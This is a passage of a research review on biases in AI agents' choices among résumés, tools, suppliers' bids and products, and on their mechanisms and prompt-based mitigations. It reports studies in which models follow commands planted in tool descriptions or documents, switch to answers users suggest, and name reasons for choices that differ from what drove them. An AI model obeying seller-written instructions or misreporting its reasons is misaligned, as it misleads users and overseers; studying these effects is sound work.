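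The experimenter would need dozens of pairs of hobbies, because a single hobby can suggest other things about an applicant, as a theremin might suggest technical ability. The experimenter could use public training text, such as the text used for the OLMo models, to estimate how common each hobby is. Human raters could judge what each hobby suggests about an applicant's gender, ethnicity, class and skills, and the experimenter could keep only the pairs in which both hobbies suggest similar things. These associations can affect rankings. In a 2024 experiment by Glazko and colleagues, which Keita and colleagues cite, adding disability-related awards to a résumé lowered GPT-4's ranking of it, although an award would normally help.

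If the model favoured the theremin player, experimenters could measure the effect by counting how many months of relevant work they had to remove from that résumé before the model chose the two applicants equally often. If hobbies changed as few decisions as names did for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the experiment would need at least 1,000 pairs of applicants to detect a gap of 2 percentage points.

Unusual credentials are harder to test because a rare certificate may be real evidence of an applicant's ability. One solution is to describe the same 40-hour SQL course and final exam on both résumés, but give the certificate an ordinary name on one and an odd name on the other. To test unusual career paths, both résumés could list the same five years of relevant work, preceded by two years as a shop assistant on one and two years as a circus acrobat on the other. Human ratings would matter even more here,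 since a recruiter might reasonably see the circus work as a sign of discipline or of restlessness.

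## Choosing tools and suppliers

An AI agent often has to choose between tools that do the same job. A tool is a program that the agent can call for something it can't do alone, such as fetching a weather forecast. The agent usually sees only each tool's name, a short description and a list of required inputs, such as a city, and not how fast or reliable the tool is. The provider writes the description, and the usual systems don't ensure that it matches how the tool performs.

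### Editing the description of an identical tool

In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave a model user requests that each needed one tool, along with two copies of that tool. The copies worked identically, but the researchers edited the description of one. They ran 516 tests per edit and listed each copy first in half of them, because order alone can affect the choice. When both descriptions were the same, Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, used the first tool in 76.7% of tests and never used the second.

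The table shows how many times as often the models used the edited tool as the original.

| Edit to the description | GPT-4.1 | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Most effective, and should be called whenever possible | 7.5 | 7.8 |
| Most effective | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Should be called whenever possible | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Actively maintained | 4.3 | 1.8 |
| Example of use | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| Longer description | 1.3 | 1.0 |
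| Trusted by OpenAI | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Trusted by over 100,000 users | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Translation into another language | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Six of the edits together | 12.2 | 11.2 |

The most effective single edit combined a boast with a command. "Should be called whenever possible" doesn't describe the tool, so a model that acts on it treats a seller's text as an instruction. "Actively maintained," however, would be a good reason to prefer a tool if true.

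Standing out did little by itself. The translation, usually into Chinese, had almost no effect, although it must have looked conspicuous beside a plain English description. The nearly meaningless sentence "This function is contributed to" raised GPT-4.1's use of the tool to only 1.2 times the original's and did not raise Qwen's.

Across ten models, mostly small open ones, the tool edited to include both the boast and the command had a correct usage rate of 81.8%, compared with 7.3% for the original. When it competed with the version that had all six edits, including the same boast and command, the rates were almost equal (36.8% and 38.3%). The wording lost most of its effect once the competing tool had it too, as did the clinical claim in Chu and Hou's skincare lists.

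The results for o4 Mini were odd. The description with the boast and command won 87.2% to 0%, but the one with all six edits beat the original only 45.4% to 37.8%. So much praise may have made the model less likely to choose it, but that doesn't easily explain why the same description won 79.6% to 6.2% against one that was merely longer.

Because the two tools were identical, none of these choices left the user worse off. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) tested similar cues on choices that had a right answer, and found that they led models to choose wrongly more often. Affiliations such as Google DeepMind or MIT lowered accuracy by up to 32.5%, with the largest drop in Gemini 3 Pro, and claims such as "12k+ GitHub stars" lowered it by 8% to 25.5%. Sneh, Yan and colleagues (2025) showed in *ToolTweak* that sellers can also optimise a tool's name and description so that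 models choose it more often.

### Real tools with their own descriptions

The main experiment in *BiasBusters* (Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues, 2025) used providers' own descriptions of their services. The researchers assembled ten groups of five online services from the marketplace RapidAPI. The services in each group did the same job, such as forecasting the weather or identifying a language. Each group had 100 requests that any of its services could handle. Each request ran five times, with the list of services rotated so that each came first once.

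To measure bias, they compared each service's share of the choices, Pᵢ, with the equal share of one fifth:

δ = ½ (|P₁ − 1/5| + … + |P₅ − 1/5|)

If one service gets 60% of the choices and the other four get 10% each, δ is 0.4, meaning 40% of the choices would have to move to make the shares equal. The maximum is 0.8, when one service gets all the choices. The same formula, applied to positions in the list, measures position bias.

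| Model | Bias toward particular services | Bias toward particular positions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.249 | 0.504 |

Blankenstein and colleagues also average the two columns, which gives 0.25 to 0.38. A model that always chose the same service would average only 0.4, as would one that always chose the first service listed. GPT-4.1 mini and DeepSeek come close to that, both at 0.377.

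Equal shares are a benchmark of fairness to providers. A user loses nothing if the agent always calls the same good service, so a high score doesn't show that the agent served the user badly. The user is harmed if the service it favours is slow, expensive or unreliable, which may not be clear from the descriptions.

The best predictor of selection was how closely a service's description matched the user's request. The correlation was 0.41 for Qwen and 0.33 for Gemini, but 0.11 for GPT-4.1 mini, which could be chance. Matching words is a sensible way to find a suitable tool, but a poor reason to choose one of five suitable tools over the others. The length of the name and description and the number of promotional words had correlations of at most 0.13, none distinguishable from zero.

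Together, the seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation in selection rates, depending on the model. The lower figure, for GPT-4.1 mini, is about what seven irrelevant features would explain by chance in a sample of 50 services, so the regression provides almost no information about how that model chooses.

The weak result for promotional words doesn't necessarily contradict Faghih and colleagues, because the two studies tested different things. Blankenstein and colleagues counted words like "efficient" and "robust" in ordinary descriptions, whereas Faghih and colleagues added superlatives and commands and changed nothing else.

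When Blankenstein and colleagues edited the text, descriptions mattered more than names. Replacing the description of Gemini's favourite service with random text shifted its choices by 0.42 on the same scale, averaged over the groups. Swapping the descriptions of the most and least popular services shifted them by 0.34, though in some groups the swap changed little. Changing only names had smaller and less consistent effects. One of these changes was close to a direct test of an odd name, since it gave the favourite a random string as its name and left its four rivals with ordinary names. The results don't show that models are reliably drawn to such a name or put off by it.

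Familiarity had a clearer effect. The researchers trained Qwen3 8B further on about 3.5 million tokens of text full of references to one language-identification service. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.8%, still below the 20% it would get if the choices were split equally.

### Scoring suppliers' bids

Procurement is formal buying by a company or government, in which suppliers submit written bids and evaluators score them. In the closest experiment, Finnegan McKinley, Anne Dohmen and Vincent Castillo had OpenAI's o3, Grok-3-Mini and DeepSeek R1 score 123 proposals for 31 public IT projects in Ohio, then compared the scores with those of experienced procurement staff. The study was published in the *Journal of Business Logistics* in 2026 and summarised in Supply Chain Now's *AI Is Good at Picking Qualified Suppliers*.

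The models agreed fairly well with the staff on whether a bid met the basic requirements, such as certifications and documents, and their scores were fairly stable across repeated evaluations. But when bidders tried to set themselves apart with claims about innovation, past experience or added value, the models could give the same text meaningfully different scores in different runs. The summary gives no figures for the agreement or the volatility.

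Unstable scores mean that the weight on a distinctive claim varies between runs, not that it is too high on average. Compliance scores may also be more stable partly because they have little room to vary if nearly every serious bidder meets the minimum requirements. A test of overweighting would add one unusual but irrelevant claim to a bid and check whether its average score rose.

Most other research on suppliers studies different tasks. *One for All* (2025) had older models grade suppliers using criteria with explicit weights, including 26% for delivery, but it measured whether they reached the right grade, not whether they gave one criterion too much weight. *EconEvals* (2025) tests buying within a budget, and *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studies bargaining over a deal. J-PAL's *Scaling AI in Public Procurement to Enhance Competition and Performance* describes a trial in Chile of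 AI that helps officials write requests and suppliers prepare bids. NASCIO (2025), an association of US state technology officials, describes a framework from Georgia that automates the scoring of proposals but lists empirical validation as a future enhancement.

There is so little direct evidence that the tool experiments are a useful guide to what might go wrong. A bid, like a tool description, is written by the seller and can contain boasts, famous clients and user counts. Published criteria should limit the effect of these claims, because the model has to score specific things instead of picking a favourite, but they may not remove it. In Malacaria and Zhang's test, the name "optimal defender" raised the score of a weak set of security measures even when the models were instructed to judge by risk reduction.

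Order could matter even more than wording. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where agents choose restaurants and contractors, the first proposal to arrive won 60% to 100% of the time and the third almost never did. GCA's *How to evaluate bids* (2022) explains that UK government buyers start evaluating bids only after the deadline, so a fast reply shouldn't earn this advantage in formal procurement. But a model that reads all the bids together could still favour whichever comes first in its prompt.

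Scoring each bid separately removes that problem and may reduce others. The Manhattan Institute's *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* describes a study in which models preferred résumés with female names in pairwise choices but showed no apparent gap when scoring résumés one at a time. But models tend to be too generous in subjective reviews, according to research by Rainer Michael Rilke and Dirk Sliwka described in IZA's *AI as the evaluator* (2026). If most bids score near the top, a small irrelevant cue can decide the winner.

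Two biases could remain even with separate scoring. One is a preference for long bids, which varies by model. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that two Gemini models and a Llama model favoured answers that had been lengthened only with padding, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter versions. The other is a bias for or against certain kinds of bidder. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs* (Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu, 2026) found that models favoured Western companies and penalised defence and pharmaceutical firms, although it didn't test bids.

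Audits would catch some of these errors. Ohio publicly posts its requests for proposals, any amendments and the contracts it awards (Ohio Administrative Code, *The request for proposal process*, 2026). Rerunning the model on the same bids would reveal unstable scores. A consistent bias toward long bids or famous clients would look the same in every run, so an auditor would have to change those details and score the bids again to detect it.

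### How sellers respond to AI buyers

These experiments hold prices fixed or set them at random, but real sellers would adjust their prices and descriptions to suit the agents. Guo and colleagues work out what happens to prices if the agent has none of these biases.

In their model, three firms sell products of high, middle and low quality. A shopping platform carries two of them, and without AI, shoppers compare only those two. A product of quality q and price p is worth θq − p to a shopper, where θ is how much the shopper cares about quality. In the equilibrium without AI, price stands out, so shoppers multiply quality by a discount factor δ. The AI agent doesn't discount quality. It considers all three products and picks the one with the highest θq − p. The firms know all this when they set their prices.

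Suppose the three qualities are 10, 8 and 2, θ is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and δ is 0.7. The paper's formulas then give these prices:

| Who chooses, and from what | High quality | Middle quality | Low quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shoppers, from high and middle | 8.75 | 3.50 | |
| Shoppers, from high and low | 29.47 | | 2.95 |
| Agent, from all three | 12.35 | 4.71 | 0.59 |

If the platform carries the high- and middle-quality products, introducing the agent raises their prices by 41% and 34%, respectively. Without the agent, shoppers counted only 70% of the difference in quality, which made the two products seem more alike and forced the firms to compete on price. Counting the full difference would by itself raise the prices to 12.50 and 5.00, and competition from the cheap third product lowers them only slightly. Shoppers' total surplus, the true value of what they buy minus what they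 pay, falls by about 6%, even though the agent picks the best available product for each of them.

If the platform carries the high- and low-quality products instead, both prices fall by more than half, because the agent introduces a closer rival. An unbiased agent can therefore raise or lower prices, depending on which products shoppers were comparing before.

Guo and colleagues also study an assistant that recommends the two best products and leaves the choice to the shopper. Some shoppers who used to buy the high-quality product now see it next to the middle one. The smaller gap in quality makes the high-quality product's higher price stand out, so they switch to the middle one, and some lose more in quality than they save. This can happen even when the high-quality product costs less than before.

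Affonso (2026), in *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets*, starts from the opposite assumption. The simulation has six sellers, a platform and an agent with fixed biases. The agent scores each product on quality and price, then adds bonuses for a good position, an endorsement badge, promotional wording and a decoy that makes the product look better. By trial and error, the platform learns how much to let sellers' payments affect the ranking, and the sellers learn how much to pay and how heavily to promote themselves.

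Consumer surplus was 37.1% lower than in a market that ranked products by quality and had no manipulation. It was 27.0% lower when only the platform learned, and 9.6% higher when only the sellers learned. Better sellers had higher margins and could invest more in their descriptions, so persuasive wording became a sign of quality. That may not hold in real markets, because a language model can rewrite a listing for almost nothing, which worse sellers can afford too.

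Position bias caused most of the loss, which was 29.4% when the agent had no other bias. The platform controls the ranking, so it can sell the positions that the agent favours.

The experiments favour Affonso's assumption. Cherep and colleagues call shopping agents "strongly biased choosers", and a sentence of praise can determine which of two identical tools a model chooses. Guo and colleagues' agent is a fair approximation of real agents mainly when the user states a need that only one product meets, as in the shop-shelf tests. But the size of the loss Affonso describes depends on a top position having 8 to 10 times the effect of differences in quality and price. In ABxLab and ACES, ratings and prices had large effects, and the favoured position varied by model.

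A biased agent could also worsen the price increase in Guo and colleagues' model. Suppose the agent also decides whether to buy, and gives quality 20% too much weight, perhaps because it relies too heavily on ratings. Prices in their formula are proportional to the weight on quality, so every price in the agent's row would rise by 20%.

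## What attention, word frequency and training can explain

A model can choose one of two identical tools because its description contains a boast, and it can choose an option with a famous name over nine otherwise equal ones. Attention, word frequency and post-training could each explain such effects, but they predict different things. If attention is responsible, the model should attend more to whatever stands out, and removing the extra attention should undo the effect. If word frequency is responsible, models should prefer names that are common in their training text, which is the opposite of preferring unusual ones. If post-training is responsible, expert claims and best-seller lines should affect a model that has only been pretrained much less than the assistant built from it.

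### How an attention head works

A transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, keeps a long list of numbers, called a vector, for every token in the prompt. Each layer updates these vectors, partly through attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. For each token, a head goes through four steps:

1. It computes a query from that token's vector, and a key from the vector of every token up to that point.
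2. It multiplies the query by each key to get a score, which is high when the two match.
3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 67%, 24% and 9%.
4. It computes a value from each token's vector, averages the values using the weights, and adds the result to the current token's vector.

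The queries and keys therefore determine which tokens a head draws from, and the values determine what it copies. The model's next token depends only on the last token's vector after the final layer. To choose between two hotel rooms by answering A or B, the model has to get everything relevant about the rooms into that vector.

A high attention weight shows that a head drew heavily on a token, but the information it copied may be irrelevant to the choice, or later layers may not use it. Models also put a disproportionate share of attention on the first few tokens of a prompt, whatever those tokens mean. By the middle layers, the vector at the word "smartphone" also contains information from the words before it, so a head that attends to that position can pick up information about those words too.

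Researchers have argued for years about whether attention explains a model's predictions. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes experiments from 2019 that changed attention patterns drastically without changing a model's predictions. Others replied that such results don't rule out attention as an explanation. Comparing attention weights alone can't settle the question. For example, *Investigating the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Prompts* (2025) reports that adding a bias to a prompt raised the attention on the answer "B" by about 0.009 in Vicuna, an open model. That increase could have caused a change in the model's answers or just accompanied it.

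In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation marks in every head of four small models that had no post-training. The largest bonus raised the attention on these tokens by 16% to 24%. Predictions didn't improve significantly in GPT-2 or the smaller of two Llama models. In Meta's OPT, gains at short distances roughly cancelled losses at longer ones. The larger Llama seemed to get worse, but the researchers ran it only twice.

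They conclude that average attention mostly reflects a computation that happens elsewhere. Their evidence has little bearing on a price in a list of products, because they tested grammatical words in models with at most 3.2 billion parameters. They also boosted every attention head equally, which could easily miss an effect that depends on a few heads.

### Finding the heads that matter

Activation patching can identify those few. *PatchLens* (2026) explains the method with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", which the model completes with Paris and Rome. The researcher runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with one internal value replaced by the matching value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer shifts toward Paris, that value carried information that distinguishes the two cities.

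*How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) used patching to study why persuasive text changes a model's answer. Models from four open families answered multiple-choice factual questions with four options, once after a neutral sentence and once after a passage arguing for a wrong answer. When the passage changed the answer, the researchers restored one component at a time to its state in the neutral run. Most components made almost no difference. In Llama 3, the largest effect came from one attention head in layer 17.

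The researchers then restored only that head's attention weights, not its values, which raised the probability of the right answer by 42 percentage points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised it by 47 points. The head copies whichever option it attends to rather than weighing the evidence for each. Heads in earlier layers pick up keywords from the persuasive passage and alter the vectors of the options, which redirects the later head to the wrong option. Sun, Kong and colleagues found the same mechanism when models chose the best of four web documents, one of which contained an instruction to favour it.

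So attention can carry a cue's effect through to a choice, at least in multiple-choice questions. This result is also compatible with Dangal and Shakya's, since averaging over every head would hide a change in one. But the passages gave reasons for choosing a particular answer, which a high price or a rare feature does not do. Showing whether a distinctive attribute also redirects these heads would require the same patching experiment on product choices. Sun and colleagues, who measured how shopping cues changed the weights on price and quality, recommend causal tests of this kind. They estimated those weights from choices because they doubt that attention to tokens corresponds to human attention.

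Another intervention is steering, which pushes a model's internal state in a chosen direction. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) fitted such a direction to the choices that Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 122B made between pairs of tasks. The direction predicted preferences between new tasks, and steering along it changed the models' choices.

Changing information inside a model can change its choice even if the model doesn't normally rely on that information. *The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes between information a model contains, information it uses when choosing, and information that can change the choice when altered. In a version of Qwen2.5 without post-training, information about incentives had little influence on ordinary choices, but amplifying it still changed them.

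### Word frequency

In pretraining, a model gets far more practice predicting common names than rare ones. *Distributed Specialization* (2025) describes representing and generating rare tokens as a persistent difficulty for language models. When someone asks an open question such as "Which drill should I buy?", the model has to produce a brand name itself, so a rarely mentioned brand starts at a disadvantage whatever its merits.

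*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) compares pretraining, which adapts a model to predict the next token, with a theory that human memory is adapted to predict which information a person will need next. On that theory, a name that was often needed in the past should come to mind more easily.

When a model chooses from a list, the name is already in the prompt and the answer may just be "A". Cao and colleagues gave models a list of short facts, each placing a person in a location, then asked whether particular facts had been on it. Replacing the words with meaningless strings affected the models less than it affects people. An odd name therefore seems to be little obstacle once it is in the prompt, which fits the finding that typed decision models handled random strings about as well as neutral labels. Word frequency probably affects choices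 from a list through what the model has learned about a brand, not through how easily it can produce the name.

The same experiments suggest another way that familiarity could mislead a model. As more facts shared the same person or location, the models still recognised nearly all the facts they had studied, but they more often accepted false statements that recombined familiar parts. The experiments didn't involve choices between products, but a shopping agent comparing many similar products might likewise attribute one product's feature to another, even if the feature wasn't striking.

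The evidence doesn't suggest that rarity makes a token stand out inside the model. *Distributed Specialization* identifies a group of neurons with an unusually large influence on predictions of rare tokens. *No Clustering, No Routing* (2025) tested whether attention sends rare tokens to such neurons by a special route and found that rare and common tokens go through the same attention patterns. This work concerns next-token prediction, and a related study, *Emergent Specialization* (2025), leaves open whether its findings extend to tasks such as answering questions.

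Word frequency predicts that models will prefer familiar options to unusual ones, as they did in the lists with one real skincare brand. The apparent preference for first names with rare letters contradicts this prediction, but it is based on only about six names. Frequency also can't explain why "recommended by audio experts" influenced GPT-4o's choices far more than "chosen by over 1,000 customers", since both are ordinary phrases.

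The *BiasBusters* experiment comes closest to a causal test. Extra training on text about one online service made Qwen3 8B choose it more often, but that text may also have taught the model what the service was good for. A cleaner test would train copies of a model on the same few facts about an invented brand, repeating them a different number of times for each copy. If ease of production matters, repetition should help the brand more when the model answers open questions than when it chooses from a list.

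### What post-training adds

Early results on post-training were mixed. According to Kraishan, one group found that intuitive errors common in earlier GPT models had weakened or vanished in ChatGPT. Itzhak and colleagues' *Instructed to Bias* (2024) found that other biases were stronger in models trained to follow instructions than in the same models before that training.

In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) made the comparison for misleading cues. They gave five open models multiple-choice questions with and without a cue. Some cues were remarks such as "I've grown to believe that C is the answer". Others were distracting facts or arguments, worked examples with wrong answers, or a fake earlier answer from the assistant. The table shows how often each model was right without the cue but switched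 to the suggested wrong answer with it.

| Model | Switches before post-training | Switches after post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral 7B | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

These counts probably exaggerate the difference, because a model that gave the same letter to every question would never switch and so would look resistant to the cue. But the models' internal states also differed. In the four models other than Qwen, the trace of a cue was several times weaker before post-training, and it was clearest for explicit suggestions from the user.

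Qwen may differ from the other models because Alibaba used earlier post-trained Qwen models to filter its pretraining text and write some of it. The model could therefore have learned an assistant's habits before post-training began. Gupta and colleagues raise this possibility but couldn't test it.

Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They took two older models, OLMo 7B and T5 11B, and trained each on its own instruction data and on the other's, three times with different random seeds. They scored every version on 32 biases. Versions that shared their pretraining had more similar patterns of bias than versions that shared their instruction data.

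The two results are compatible because Gupta and colleagues compared models with and without post-training, whereas every model in the swap had been post-trained. Post-training of almost any kind might make a model follow cues, while pretraining determines which biases are strongest. Instruction tuning did change the sizes of some biases in the original versions of the swapped models. On a scale from −1 to 1, one measure of belief bias, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable, went from about 0 to 0.50 in T5 and to −0.32 in OLMo.

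None of this directly tests expert endorsements of products. A suggested answer is fairly like a recommendation on a shopping page, so post-training is a plausible source of sensitivity to both. It may also teach a model to assume that whatever the user supplies is relevant. Sun and colleagues suggest that post-training could also offset any gain in rationality from size. To test whether it makes models sensitive to endorsements, researchers could show pairs of matched products, with and without an expert's recommendation, to the copies of OLMo saved after each stage of training.

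### Striking properties

Models might also learn from human-written training text to overweight striking facts. *CogBias* (2026) notes that such text is full of human biases, and the paper includes a family of biases in which the form of information distorts judgment. An October 2026 study provides evidence against a simple version of this explanation.

Abassy, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do LLMs Accept Generics?*, studied generic statements, which describe a kind of thing without saying how many members they apply to. People accept "Mosquitoes carry malaria" although few mosquitoes do. One explanation is that a dangerous or otherwise striking property needs little evidence. Another is that the property is distinctive, because an insect that carries malaria is very likely to be a mosquito. An earlier study of people fitted this formula to statements about features:

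A = −1.81 + 0.04P + 1.16C − 0.01PC

A is how acceptable the statement is, from −3 to 3. P is the percentage of the kind expected to have the property, and C is how strongly the property identifies the kind, also from −3 to 3. If 10% of a kind have the property, A is about 1.2 when C is 2.5, so people would accept the statement. When C is 0, A is about −1.4, and they would reject it.

Twelve models rated the 84 statements from that study and 732 others that occur in ordinary text. They combined P and C in roughly the same way as people, though less clearly. They also correctly identified which properties were striking, but gave this almost no weight. Where strikingness seemed to matter, it mostly lowered a statement's acceptability, largely because striking properties are rare. The most important factor was whether the model judged the statement to be true.

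The models contain information about strikingness that can affect their judgment, but they hardly use it in this task. Steering the six smaller models strongly along the direction for strikingness raised acceptability ratings by 0.22 to 0.51 points. But when Abassy and colleagues changed a statement's strikingness only by as much as real statements differ, ratings moved by at most 0.07 points. The same kind of change in how true a statement seemed moved ratings by up to 1.8 points.

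The result is evidence against the idea that models accept a claim because it is dramatic. Models may still resemble people in this respect, since recent work found that danger affects human judgments only when a property is neither very rare nor very common. The result also leaves open whether vivid wording affects models' choices, because the striking statements stood out for their facts rather than their phrasing. A longer description of a hotel's harbour view can make the room more attractive without making any claim more believable.

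### Can a model say what decided its choice?

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested how far models can be trusted when asked why they chose something. Four model families, each with and without reasoning, chose between two options described by four attributes. For drugs, these were efficacy, adherence, safety and durability, each rated low, medium or high. Each option was better than the other on at least one attribute. The model gave its choice and named the most important attribute.

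The researchers fitted a logit regression to each model's choices on 400 problems, then used it to infer the reasons for the model's choices on 100 new problems. An attribute's contribution to a choice is its weight multiplied by the difference between the options on that attribute. For example, efficacy might have a weight of 1.5 and safety a weight of 1. If drug A is one level better than drug B on efficacy and two levels better on safety, efficacy contributes 1.5 and safety contributes 2. Safety is then the inferred reason for choosing A, although efficacy has the larger weight.

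The regression predicted 80.4% of the new choices, but the attribute the model named matched the inferred one only 61.0% of the time. Turning on reasoning improved the match for three of the four families but worsened it for Ministral, whose reasoning version is a separately trained model.

Many mismatches occurred when the two largest contributions were similar. In those cases, the named and inferred attributes differed 42% of the time, compared with 11% when one contribution was much larger than the other. To find out which attribute mattered when the two differed, Freedman and Toni changed the problems in 314 mismatches, either removing an attribute from both options or setting it to medium for both.

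| Attribute changed | Choice changed after removing it | Choice changed after equalising it |
|---|---|---|
| The one inferred from behaviour | 59.2% | 59.6% |
| The one the model named | 36.0% | 30.6% |

The inferred attribute was therefore the better guide to what the choice depended on. The agreement between the columns supports this, because a missing attribute might itself affect a model's choice, whereas an equalised one shouldn't. Some of the changes are noise, since two answers to the same problem disagreed about 27% of the time across the study when only the order or the random sampling differed. Changing the attribute the model named may have had little effect beyond this noise, which makes its explanation look even weaker. The 314 cases come from three models without reasoning, and only from problems where the two attributes differed.

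Freedman and Toni also tested unusual attributes by replacing durability with packaging symmetry or the thickness of the label's border in two versions of the drug problems. The models named the irrelevant attribute in at most 0.3% of cases, and the regression identified it as the main reason in at most 1.6%. Models can therefore easily ignore an odd attribute when the goal is clear, which here was the best outcome for patients over five years. This doesn't rule out a small effect, because an attribute can influence a choice without being the main reason for it.

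Written reasoning has a similar weakness. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) examines whether reasoning models encode a decision to use a tool before they write any reasoning. If they do, the reasoning may justify the decision instead of producing it.

Still, models' reports about their own weights can be partly accurate. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 characters, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo. Each character had five randomly chosen attribute weights, and the training examples showed the choices but not the weights. When asked for the weights in a fresh conversation, the trained model gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices. For the original GPT-4o, which hadn't seen the examples, the correlation was only 0.10, so common sense can't explain the result.

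Training GPT-4o on correct reports for half of the characters raised the correlation for the other half to 0.74. The training also made the model's reports more accurate for choices whose weights the researchers hadn't taught it, which are the ones a shopper or recruiter would want explained.

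## Ways to reduce the errors

A model can learn to report that a line calling a product a best-seller decided its choice, but the same line may still decide its next choice. To reduce the error, a developer has to change the instructions, the information the model sees, how its answers become a decision, or the model's internal state.

### Instructions

Rewording the prompt is the cheapest fix to try. In ACES, the mock shop with randomised product pages, Besbes and colleagues tested two altered prompts. The first told the agent not to be influenced by a product's position and to judge only its title or description, price, ratings, number of reviews "and perhaps tags". The second added one sentence, "The user is price sensitive." These are the coefficients for Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the original prompt rerun in September 2025:

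| Feature | Original prompt | Ignore position | Ignore position, price-sensitive user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top row | 0.659 | 0.420 | −0.206 |
| "Overall Pick" badge | 2.183 | 1.482 | 0.285 |
| Rating, per star | 5.739 | 5.965 | 1.453 |
| Price (logarithm) | −1.957 | −2.035 | −6.612 |

The first prompt cut Gemini's bias toward the top row by about a third but made no clear difference for GPT-4.1. The prompt also cut the weight on the "Overall Pick" badge by about a third, although the badge has nothing to do with position. The phrase "perhaps tags" may explain this, since a model could read it as a hint that the badge might not count.

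As with the hotel rooms, dividing the weights by the price coefficient makes them easier to compare. The badge offset a price increase of about 205% under the original prompt, 107% under the first altered prompt and 4% under the second. A tenth of a star offset an increase of about 34% under both the original prompt and the first altered prompt, and 2% under the second.

The sentence about price nearly eliminated the badge's effect, but it also more than tripled the price coefficient and cut the rating coefficient by three-quarters. With those weights, Gemini would give up a full star for a product about 20% cheaper. That may suit someone on a very tight budget, but it puts too much weight on price for a shopper who also wants to avoid a badly rated washing machine. The prompt didn't specify how tight the budget was, and the size of the shift varied between models. The price coefficient grew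 to 3.2 times its original size for Claude Sonnet 4 and 5.8 times for GPT-4.1.

In ABxLab, which edits shop pages before an agent reads them, Cherep and colleagues gave six models short descriptions of the user. When the description said the user highly valued expert recommendations, the agents followed the sales message almost every time and mostly stopped responding to price and rating. When it said the user didn't trust experts, the message lost nearly all its effect, while price and rating kept a strong influence. Telling agents which cue to discount therefore interfered less with their use of price and rating than telling them which cue to prioritise. But the instruction is still imprecise, because an agent that dismisses all experts also dismisses a sound recommendation from Wirecutter.

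Explaining a bias to the model doesn't reliably help either. In the hiring study, Valkanova and Yordanov added a warning that described the decoy effect, gave an example and recommended ways to avoid it. The warning didn't significantly reduce the average effect in GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With GPT-4, it reduced or reversed the effect for house cleaners and social psychologists, but slightly increased it for some other jobs. The effect also didn't differ significantly between four descriptions of the recruiter's role, which varied in length, flattery and advice about bias. The study covered only six jobs, too few to rule out a modest average benefit, but an employer couldn't rely on the warning to help with any particular vacancy.

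Zheng, Tian and Rizoiu tested a one-line reminder, "When using external information, evaluate it critically", on the choices between a cautious and a less cautious action. The table shows how often five open models chose the less cautious action.

| Prompt | No report | After a negative report | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the reminder | 42.7% | 28.6% | 14.1 points |
| With the reminder | 34.2% | 25.4% | 8.8 points |

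The reminder made the models more cautious both with and without a negative report. The gap shrank by 37% because their choices shifted more when there was no report. This reduction narrowly misses statistical significance after correction for the number of comparisons (p = 0.067), and the reminder didn't reduce the effect of positive reports at all.

A reminder to stay objective reduced the effect of the opposing Reddit opinions by 15% to 20%. That figure is smaller but easier to interpret, because it comes from comparing two passages directly and doesn't depend on what the models choose without a passage.

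Telling a model to ignore something can make its decisions worse, as Christian and Mazor (2026) found in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about a person, such as whether to approve a loan, to Qwen2.5 7B and GPT-4.1. Each decision came in eight versions that combined two genders with four races, plus a version that mentioned neither. Researchers can compare a model's answers with and without this information to see how much it affected a particular decision, which they can't do with a human recruiter. The table gives the average size of the difference in log-odds.

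| Prompt | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Don't discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Answer as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Consider only a version without them | 3.81 | 7.25 |

A difference of 3.85 would raise a model's chance of answering yes from 50% to 98%. But if a model already answers yes 99% of the time, that chance can rise by at most one percentage point, so these figures don't show how often the decision would change.

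The first three instructions somewhat reduced the differences between groups, but both models still favoured Black people, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of the three. Every instruction also moved the answers further from those the models gave without the information.

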